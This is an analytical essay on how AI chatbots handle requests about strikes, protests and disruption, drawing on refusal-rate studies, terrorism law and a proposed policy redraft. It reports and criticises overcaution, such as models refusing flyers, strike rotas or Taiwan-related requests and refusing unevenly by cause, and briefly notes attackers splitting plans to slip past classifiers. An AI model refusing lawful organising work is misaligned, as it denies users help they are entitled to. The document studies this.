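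Those totals combine the social-order prompts with prompts about fraud, hate speech and other topics, so they are weak evidence of how models respond to protest in particular. The scoring method is more relevant here. An American developer could raise its model's score in the social-order category by making it refuse things that only Chinese regulators had asked companies to prevent. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that complete refusal may not be ideal because countries have different requirements, but the benchmark still awards a point for each refusal.

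Overall refusal rates can also hide differences in which subjects models refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several systems from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of requests in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between GPT-5 at 1.2% and GPT-4.1 at 3.9%. But DeepSeek's most frequent refusals concerned subjects such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, whereas GPT-5's concerned politics and government more generally.

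### Policy text, training data and alarming words

Three things could make a model refuse a request about protest. The developer may have trained it to follow a policy that covers the request. The model may have learned from its training data that certain subjects are dangerous or forbidden. Or it may react to words such as "strike" or "shut down", which also appear in requests about air raids and cyberattacks. These causes overlap, since a model could learn to avoid a word from examples written to enforce a policy.

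The evidence counts most clearly against the idea that the word "strike" alone triggers refusals. In the study by Liu and colleagues, users who wanted to write alone about the strike topics asked for a "strike brief", an evidence-based document. These requests used the word but didn't involve organising. The American models refused only two of their 432 requests to write alone, and 72 of those requests were for strike briefs. Even if both refusals were of strike briefs, the models accepted 97% of them. The word might have more effect in a blunter request, without the official statistics and balanced arguments that these users asked for. Nobody in these studies tested the phrase "shut down".

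Confusion between writing and organising doesn't explain the Chinese models' refusals either. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of answering them, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of the political writing requests as not mobilising anyone. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify most of the requests about organising in China.

A published policy can't by itself explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Trump but not against Xi Jinping, because the same policy covers both. Anthropic's clause on illegal activity refers to the laws of the user's jurisdiction, and Australians can legally criticise Xi. GPT-5.2's behaviour looks more like the result of a general rule, since it refused about the same share of requests for both groups. But that rule can't simply be OpenAI's published limit on campaigning, because most of these flyers fall outside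 it.

Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025 when Anthropic's policy still banned campaign content, refused about 55% of the requests about permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September after a narrower rule had taken effect, refused 16%. This drop is what one would expect if the policy had shaped the training, although the two models differ in many other ways.

Zeng and colleagues link refusal rates below 10% in two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to OpenAI's January 2024 removal of its rule on military uses. But OpenAI had released one of those versions in November 2023, two months before it changed the policy. Refusals had also fallen in other categories, so OpenAI may have made its models less cautious in general.

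The best evidence for learned associations concerns Taiwan. Taiwan doesn't punish criticism of its leaders, so local speech laws can't explain why it had the fifth-highest refusal rate in the Board's study, higher than that of one restrictive country. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive places. Perhaps Taiwan appeared so often beside words like "sensitive" and "tensions" in the training data that the models treated a flyer about its president as diplomatically sensitive. But the same pattern could come from later training, in which reviewers preferred cautious answers on anything to do with China.

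Some apparent refusals may only reflect a lack of information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. It also found that some apparent refusals were only statements that the model had no information about who the person was.

The evidence shows that the place named in a request strongly affects how models respond, and that the word "strike" on its own has little effect on the responses of four American models. It doesn't separate the effects of policy from those of training data. The Board suspects that training data accounts for some of the weaker patterns and later training for the more consistent ones, but says it cannot determine the causes. Liu and colleagues give three possible explanations for the Chinese models' broad refusals: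 caution about regulators, habits carried over from safety training on other subjects, and the training data.

### A test for disruption and danger

None of these studies compares a harmless stoppage with a dangerous one. Matched pairs could do this if each pair changed a single fact or phrase. Take the drivers' union that wants a picket rota and a message to passengers:

| What changes within the pair | A gap in refusals would suggest that the model reacts to |
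|---|---|
| "Stop work at the depot" becomes "shut down the depot" | Surface words |
| The union has held the required ballot, or hasn't | Illegality |
| Drivers park the buses first, or leave them on a level crossing | Danger |
| The drivers strike over pay, or over a government policy | Politics |

Similar pairs would work for the other requests. The sit-in could block a quiet lane or the only road to a hospital, and the nurses could arrange emergency cover or not. A good model should respond the same way to both wordings in the first row and differently to the two plans in the third. The test needs to include the dangerous versions, because otherwise a model that helped with everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers should also have more than two labels, so they can distinguish a refusal from an answer that supplies the rota and asks who will look after the intensive-care patients.

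The analysis is simple, because only the pairs in which the two responses differ carry information about the change. Suppose that researchers write 200 pairs for the first row. In 30 of them the model refuses only the "shut down" version, and in 10 it refuses only the "stop work" version. The refusal rates then differ by 20 out of 200, or 10 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, gives

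$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30 - 10)^2}{30 + 10} = 10$$

If the wording made no difference, a value that large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The pairs need to describe different disputes, because sending one pair 200 times would show only how the model treats that pair.

The same pairs could help isolate the effect of policy text. Researchers could place Anthropic's clause on critical infrastructure in front of each request, then repeat the test with a version of the clause that exempts lawful strikes. If refusals fell, the wording would be affecting them, at least when the clause is in the prompt. The test wouldn't show what the model had already learned from earlier policies. For that, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the disputed examples and one without, and outsiders can't do that with Claude or GPT.

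## Writing a rule that separates disruption from danger

Before researchers can test whether an exemption for strikes changes how a model responds, somebody has to write one, and an exemption isn't the only option. A drafter who wants to keep saboteurs away from the power grid without turning away bus drivers can choose among four methods:

- An *exception clause* takes named activities, such as strikes and protests, out of a prohibition.
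- A *severity threshold* limits the prohibition to serious cases.
- A *rule about means* prohibits particular methods, such as hacking or arson, whatever their effect.
- A *danger rule* prohibits whatever puts people's lives, safety or health at risk, whatever the method.

Anthropic's usage policy already uses all four methods, but it uses none of them in its ban on disrupting critical infrastructure. Its hacking rules exempt security research that the system's owner has authorised. It bans cruelty to its models only if the cruelty is "sustained and needless". Its ban on denial-of-service attacks is a rule about means. Its safeguards for robots and other hardware apply to machinery that could injure someone, but not to household devices that could at worst cause "discomfort or inconvenience".

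A severity threshold is the easiest to add because it takes only one word, such as "serious". But British ministers and judges disagreed about whether "serious disruption" could mean anything "more than minor", and the word describes the scale of the interruption rather than its effect on people. A month without buses is a more serious disruption than ten minutes without an emergency phone line, but the phone outage is more likely to kill someone.

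A rule that prohibits certain methods, such as malware, is the easiest to apply because a reviewer only has to recognise the method. It works well against hackers and rarely affects strikers, who don't need such methods. However, it misses great damage done by ordinary means. For example, nurses who leave an intensive-care ward without replacements endanger patients simply by going home.

A rule based on whether an interruption would endanger people can handle a nurses' strike, and the ILO's committees have long used such a rule to decide which strikes a government may ban. It is difficult to apply to AI requests because whoever applies it has to predict the effects of an interruption, often from a two-line request.

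An exception clause gives organisers the most reassurance, because they can find the word "strike" in the policy. The most developed examples come from terrorism law.

### Protest in Canadian and Australian terrorism law

Canada and Australia both wrote their definitions of terrorism soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The main part of the definition in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* covers acts that people commit for a political, religious or ideological purpose, in order to intimidate the public or compel somebody to do something. The person must also intentionally bring about one of five results:

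- (A) death or serious bodily harm, through violence
- (B) danger to a person's life
- (C) a serious risk to public health or safety
- (D) substantial damage to property, if it is likely to lead to any of the first three
- (E) serious disruption of an essential service, "other than as a result of advocacy, protest, dissent or stoppage of work" that isn't intended to lead to any of the first three

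Without the exception in (E), a general strike that cut off a province's electricity to force a change of policy could count as terrorism, because the strikers would be compelling a government. Under the exception, the strike counts only if they intend to put people in danger. The government's first draft, in 2001, exempted only "lawful" protest. Parliament removed the word after critics objected that an illegal strike or a trespass could then count as terrorism.

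The Canadian exception applies only to disruption, so it doesn't help protesters accused of causing any of the other four results. Mohammad Momin Khawaja, the first person charged under the law, argued that it was vague and too broad. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, which intervened in his case, argued that the definition could still cover members of the Occupy movement or Aboriginal groups who caused substantial property damage, or who disrupted essential services in a way that risked health and safety (BCCLA, 2012). The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law (Centre for Constitutional Studies, *R v Khawaja (2012)*). Bill Blair, a Canadian minister, has said that when a protest becomes unlawful, officials "don't make the immediate nexus to terrorism" (openparliament.ca). That may be true of Canadian officials, but a classifier can rely only on the wording and its training.

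Australia's exception is wider than Canada's. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Terrorism) Act 2003* (2003), "advocacy, protest, dissent or industrial action" isn't terrorism unless the person intends to cause death or serious physical harm, endanger someone else's life, or create a serious risk to public health or safety. The exception applies to every kind of action on the Australian list, including serious damage to property and serious interference with electronic systems. Unlike Canada's list, it also allows for protesters who endanger only themselves, so people who barricade themselves in a tunnel don't lose the exception by risking their own lives.

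The two laws could treat the same fire differently. Suppose a campaigner burns down an empty warehouse in protest, hoping to intimidate the government but not to hurt anyone. Fires endanger firefighters, so a Canadian court could find that the damage was likely to put lives at risk, and the exception for disruption wouldn't apply. In Australia the campaigner could claim the exception, because it depends on intention. (Australian law does count a result as intended if the person knows it will happen in the ordinary course of events.)

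The campaigner would still face trial for arson. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Review of the definition of a ‘terrorist act’ in section 100.1* (2025) quotes a parliamentary committee's view that ordinary criminal law should normally deal with serious crimes committed during a protest. The committee admitted that the exception was "clearly not free from problems" but wanted to keep it.

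Australia may soon narrow its definition of a terrorist act. The wording hasn't changed since 2002, although governments have attached many more powers and offences to it, according to *Defining terrorism* (2026) by the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official reviewer. The Monitor completed a report on the definition in October. *Law Council lauds report on Criminal Code's 'terrorist act' definition* (So, 2026) says the report recommends specifying when damage to property or electronic systems should count, and making threats a separate offence. The Lowy Institute's *Defining terrorism, but what about the politics?* finds the case for a tighter definition persuasive. Contributors to The Strategist, a security think tank's website, support the existing exception but warn against widening it, arguing that serious property damage must still count when people commit it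 with terrorist intent.

Britain's law has no exception for protest. The Bingham Centre's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice* (2025) proposed to limit the property condition rather than add one. Its test, as Professional Security reports it, is close to Liberty's and combines a danger rule with a rule about means such as arson. A court would not have to decide whether burning a warehouse was a "protest".

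AI companies shouldn't copy Australian law's reliance on intention. Australia can imprison terrorists for life, so its legislators had good reason to protect people who meant no serious harm. Declining a request does the user far less damage than a prison sentence, and an AI company has only the user's word about what anyone intends. It can reasonably decline to help with a stoppage that is likely to kill people, even if the organisers hope it won't.

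Small changes in the wording of an exception can also change whom it covers. *Laws to combat terrorism*, an Australian Government summary for the public, exempts protest "where there is no intention to cause harm to others", while the statute refers to *serious physical* harm. Under the summary's wording, strikers who meant to cost their employer money might lose the exemption if "harm" includes financial loss.

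### Redrafting the infrastructure clause

Anthropic prohibits using its products to "facilitate the destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure" and gives examples ranging from power grids to transportation systems. Three changes would make the clause fit its apparent purpose better.

The clause could replace "disruption" with specific methods of attack. It could prohibit damaging, disabling or tampering with critical infrastructure, or overloading it by automated means, without the operator's authorisation. A railway company could then get help planning track repairs, because it is the operator, and bus drivers could get help planning a strike, because staying at home isn't tampering. An AI model would still refuse to help someone jam an ambulance service's phone lines with thousands of automated calls.

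The new wording doesn't cover a driver who abandons a bus on a level crossing, or nurses who leave a ward unstaffed. A second item could prohibit stopping a service, a workplace or traffic in a way that is likely to put other people in serious danger. This is broader than the present clause in one respect, because it isn't limited to critical infrastructure. It would also cover a crane operator who walks out with a load hanging over a street.

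The words "likely" and "serious" are necessary because any large sit-in has a good chance of delaying somebody with an urgent appointment. The rule should also apply to the plan as a whole, including its precautions. Under American law, strikers are similarly expected to take reasonable precautions to protect their employer's property. A road blockade that would otherwise trap an ambulance may be acceptable if the organisers keep a lane open.

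The rule should state what remains allowed, even though anything outside the two prohibitions is already allowed. The present clause causes trouble because its limits are only implied, and an annotator or a classifier may miss them.

The result might read:

> Do not use our products to do, or help anyone else to do, either of the following:
>
> (a) damage, disable or tamper with critical infrastructure, or overload it by automated means, without the operator's authorisation; or
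>
> (b) stop a service, a workplace or traffic in a way that, despite any precautions, is likely to put other people's lives, safety or health in serious danger.
>
> This does not prohibit help with any other interruption, such as a strike, lockout, protest or maintenance, or advice on how to make a dangerous one safe.

Item (a) would keep the current list of examples. The last sentence mentions lockouts because employers also stop work, and a bus company that locks out its drivers takes the same buses off the road as a drivers' strike would.

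The exception for strikes deliberately omits the word "lawful." Anthropic's exception for security research requires the research to comply with the law, but if the exception for strikes had the same requirement, a union that made a mistake in its ballot would come under a rule meant for saboteurs. If Anthropic wants to decline help with unlawful strikes, it should do so under its separate rule on illegal conduct.

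### Verdicts on the five requests

The verdicts below are about the infrastructure clause alone.

| Request | Current clause, read literally | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| March flyer | Prohibited. The march closes a street to buses, and the flyer brings people to it. | Allowed. Nobody tampers with anything, and the city can divert traffic in advance. |
| Bus strike | Prohibited. A strike disrupts a transportation system. | Allowed. Stranded passengers are rarely in danger if the drivers park first. |
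| Road sit-in | Prohibited. A blocked main road disrupts transport. | **Doubtful.** It depends on whether ambulances can get through. |
| Nurses' leaflet | **Doubtful.** Hospitals aren't among the examples, but the list is open-ended. | **Doubtful.** It depends on who will look after the patients. |
| Site occupation | **Doubtful.** It depends on whether the site is part of something like a railway or a power station. | **Doubtful.** The same question arises under (a), and (b) depends on whether the damaged machines could hurt somebody. |

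The redraft produces three doubtful verdicts, one more than the current clause, but a user can settle most of the three by answering a question about safety. For the sit-in, a model could ask which road the group has chosen, or write a plan that includes a lane for ambulances. For the nurses, it could draft a leaflet stating that emergency cover will stay in place and ask whether that's true. If they replied that nobody would staff intensive care, it should decline to help with the leaflet but still explain how hospitals and unions arrange cover.

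Two of these requests would also fall under other parts of Anthropic's policy. The sit-in probably breaks a traffic law, so the rule against violating "any other applicable laws" could still prevent Claude from planning it. The redraft would make little difference to the campaigners unless Anthropic also limited that rule, perhaps to serious offences. The activists at the construction site mean to destroy machinery. The rule on violence against property probably covers that whether or not the site is infrastructure, so Claude could decline that part of their plan under either version.

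### What five missed attacks would have to cost

A company might still prefer the broader clause because attackers would find it harder to get around. To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests about stopping a service, and 100 of them come from people planning attacks.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
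| Other requests blocked | 20% of 99,900, or 19,980 | 1% of 99,900, or 999 |
| Total blocked | 20,075 | 1,089 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 0.5% | 8% |

Even the narrow rule is wrong about eleven times out of twelve, because attackers are so rare. The broad rule stops five more of them, at the price of 18,981 more wrongful refusals:

$$\frac{19{,}980 - 999}{95 - 90} = \frac{18{,}981}{5} \approx 3{,}796$$

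The broad rule is therefore worth having only if missing one attacker's request does more damage than about 3,800 wrongful refusals. If each wrongful refusal costs the user £10 in lost time, a missed request would have to do more than about £38,000 of damage, or £190,000 for all five. That is a low threshold, since sabotage of a power station could easily cost millions.

But a missed request isn't the same as an attack. Many people who plan attacks never carry them out, and others would have managed without a chatbot. If the chatbot's help leads to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened in only one case out of 1,000, the attack would have to cost

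$$£38{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = £38 \text{ million}$$

Poisoning a city's water supply would do far more damage than that, while stopping a town's buses for a day would not. So the broad rule could be right for some targets and wrong for others. The rule also does the least harm where legitimate requests are rare. Hardly any union needs to know how to override the chlorine controls at a waterworks, so a company can refuse such requests freely, but many people have ordinary reasons to ask about stopping a bus service.

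The £10 estimate for a wrongful refusal is probably too low for some users. A nurse who is refused help with a leaflet loses an hour writing it herself, but a union that misses its deadline for giving notice might have to postpone a strike. But users who are refused can try another chatbot, which makes wrongful refusals less harmful. It also makes the extra blocks less useful, because attackers can do the same.

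Instead of simply blocking or answering a request, a company could also have people review what the narrow rule flags, or have the model ask a question first. Reviewing the narrow rule's 1,089 flagged requests is manageable, but the broad rule would flag more than eighteen times as many.

### Attackers who say they are protesters

Any exception for protest gives attackers a reason to call themselves protesters. A court can test such a claim with witnesses and phone records, but a chatbot usually can't. This is a strong objection to an exception that depends on the user's identity or intent.

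Under the redraft, what is allowed depends mostly on what the user asks for. Someone who claims to be a striking signaller still can't get instructions for disabling the signals, because (a) has no exception for strikers. An impostor can get a picket rota or a message to passengers, but neither is much use to a saboteur.

Some requests are harder to classify. A union might want to know when shifts change to start a strike safely, and a saboteur might want to know when the control room has the fewest staff. A model can look for details that an organiser wouldn't need, such as the location of an unguarded substation. It will sometimes be wrong, and a patient attacker could split the plan into innocent-looking questions. But a broad ban on disruption doesn't prevent that either, because the attacker can simply never mention disruption.

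### AI agents and the size of a crowd

Disruption has traditionally needed a crowd, but a botnet can replace the crowd, and so could AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making calls or filling in forms. One person with such agents could book every appointment at a passport office or submit 50,000 objections to a planning application.

A good rule would distinguish between an agent that helps people take part and one that replaces them. If an agent messages 200 drivers about a strike, each driver still decides whether to join, but if it makes 50,000 calls to the bus company, one person can cause the disruption of a mass protest without anyone else taking part. Item (a) covers overloading a target in this way when the target is critical infrastructure. Anthropic's rules against spam, fake personas and denial-of-service attacks cover much of the rest, and its policy makes users responsible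 for what their agents do.

Scale is harder to control when the participants are real. An agent could help thirty groups organise thirty sit-ins on the same morning. Each sit-in might leave a way round, but together they could cut off a hospital. The model can judge the combined effect under (b) if one user plans them all, but if thirty users plan them separately, the danger isn't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic could look for such patterns across accounts, but that would mean monitoring people who organise protests, including many who have done nothing wrong. Such monitoring seems unjustified unless there is evidence that separate protests are about to block something like an emergency ward.

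### Laws that differ between countries

A global company can't work out whether each strike is legal. Under the redraft it doesn't have to, because the rule depends on danger, and a patient without a nurse is in much the same danger in Lagos as in Leeds. Ghosh and colleagues made a similar choice for AILuminate, which applies the same safety policy in every locale.

Applying a rule based on danger still depends on local facts. An ambulance strike is less dangerous where the army provides cover, and a blocked road is more dangerous in a town with only one bridge. But a user is more likely to know these facts than the details of labour law, and a model can prompt the user for them.

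Anthropic must also obey the law where it does business, and some governments may forbid it from helping with strikes at all. In those countries it could restrict the service and tell users the law is the reason. That would be better than applying the strictest country's law to everyone. Elsewhere, Claude could warn the bus drivers that their union might be sued if it hasn't held a ballot, and then write the rota.

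### Truckers, climate campaigners and clinic blockades

Exceptions can favour some causes over others, as Britain's trade-dispute defence does. Even a general exception for "protest" may do this, because a reviewer may be quicker to call something a protest when the cause is sympathetic. One way to check for this is to change only the cause in a plan and see whether the reviewer's decision changes.

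Suppose 100 people want to block a city street for two hours and will let emergency vehicles through. They could be truckers opposed to vaccine rules, climate campaigners, or opponents of abortion. None of these groups is likely to put anyone in serious danger, so under the redraft all three should get the same help. If Anthropic's rule on illegal conduct prevents Claude from planning one of these protests, it should also prevent Claude from planning the other two.

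Such groups differ in their plans as well as their causes. The truckers who occupied central Ottawa in 2022 brought heavy lorries, stayed for about three weeks and sounded their horns at night until a court ordered them to stop. A lorry can't move aside for an ambulance as quickly as a person can, and weeks without sleep can damage people's health, so a plan like that could fail the danger test. If it does, climate campaigners who want to park lorries on the same streets for three weeks should also be refused.

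A blockade of an abortion clinic is likely to fail the redraft's test as well, because the people who can't get in are patients. Some may be bleeding or in pain, and others may be close to the legal time limit. A model that followed the redraft would decline to plan the blockade but would help the same group hold a vigil across the street. It would also refuse to help climate campaigners block a hospital entrance to protest the hospital's investments.

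Opponents of abortion could reply that the rule only looks neutral. Climate campaigners may block the coal terminal they object to, because a shipment of coal can usually wait. Anti-abortion campaigners may block an ordinary road, but not a clinic, where they believe people are being killed. The rule does affect their movement more, but only because delaying patients can hurt them, and it would apply equally to any other cause whose protests delayed patients' care.

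The rule also counts only the danger that a blockade creates, not the danger that the protesters hope to prevent. This excludes what each group probably considers its best argument. Opponents of abortion believe they are saving lives, climate campaigners point to deaths from heat and floods, and some of the truckers thought the vaccines were dangerous. A company that accepted one of these arguments would have to assess the others. Excluding all three lets the company avoid judging the causes, but it will sometimes refuse to help with a blockade that would have prevented more harm than it caused.

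Some disagreement remains even then, because any rule about danger to health depends on what counts as health care. Anthropic wouldn't have to decide whether abortion is wrong, but the rule counts abortion as medical care and delaying it as potentially harmful, which some of the blockaders would dispute.

Neutral wording doesn't guarantee neutral behaviour, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's uneven refusals of protest flyers showed. Anthropic could test for this with blockade plans that differ only in the cause they support.
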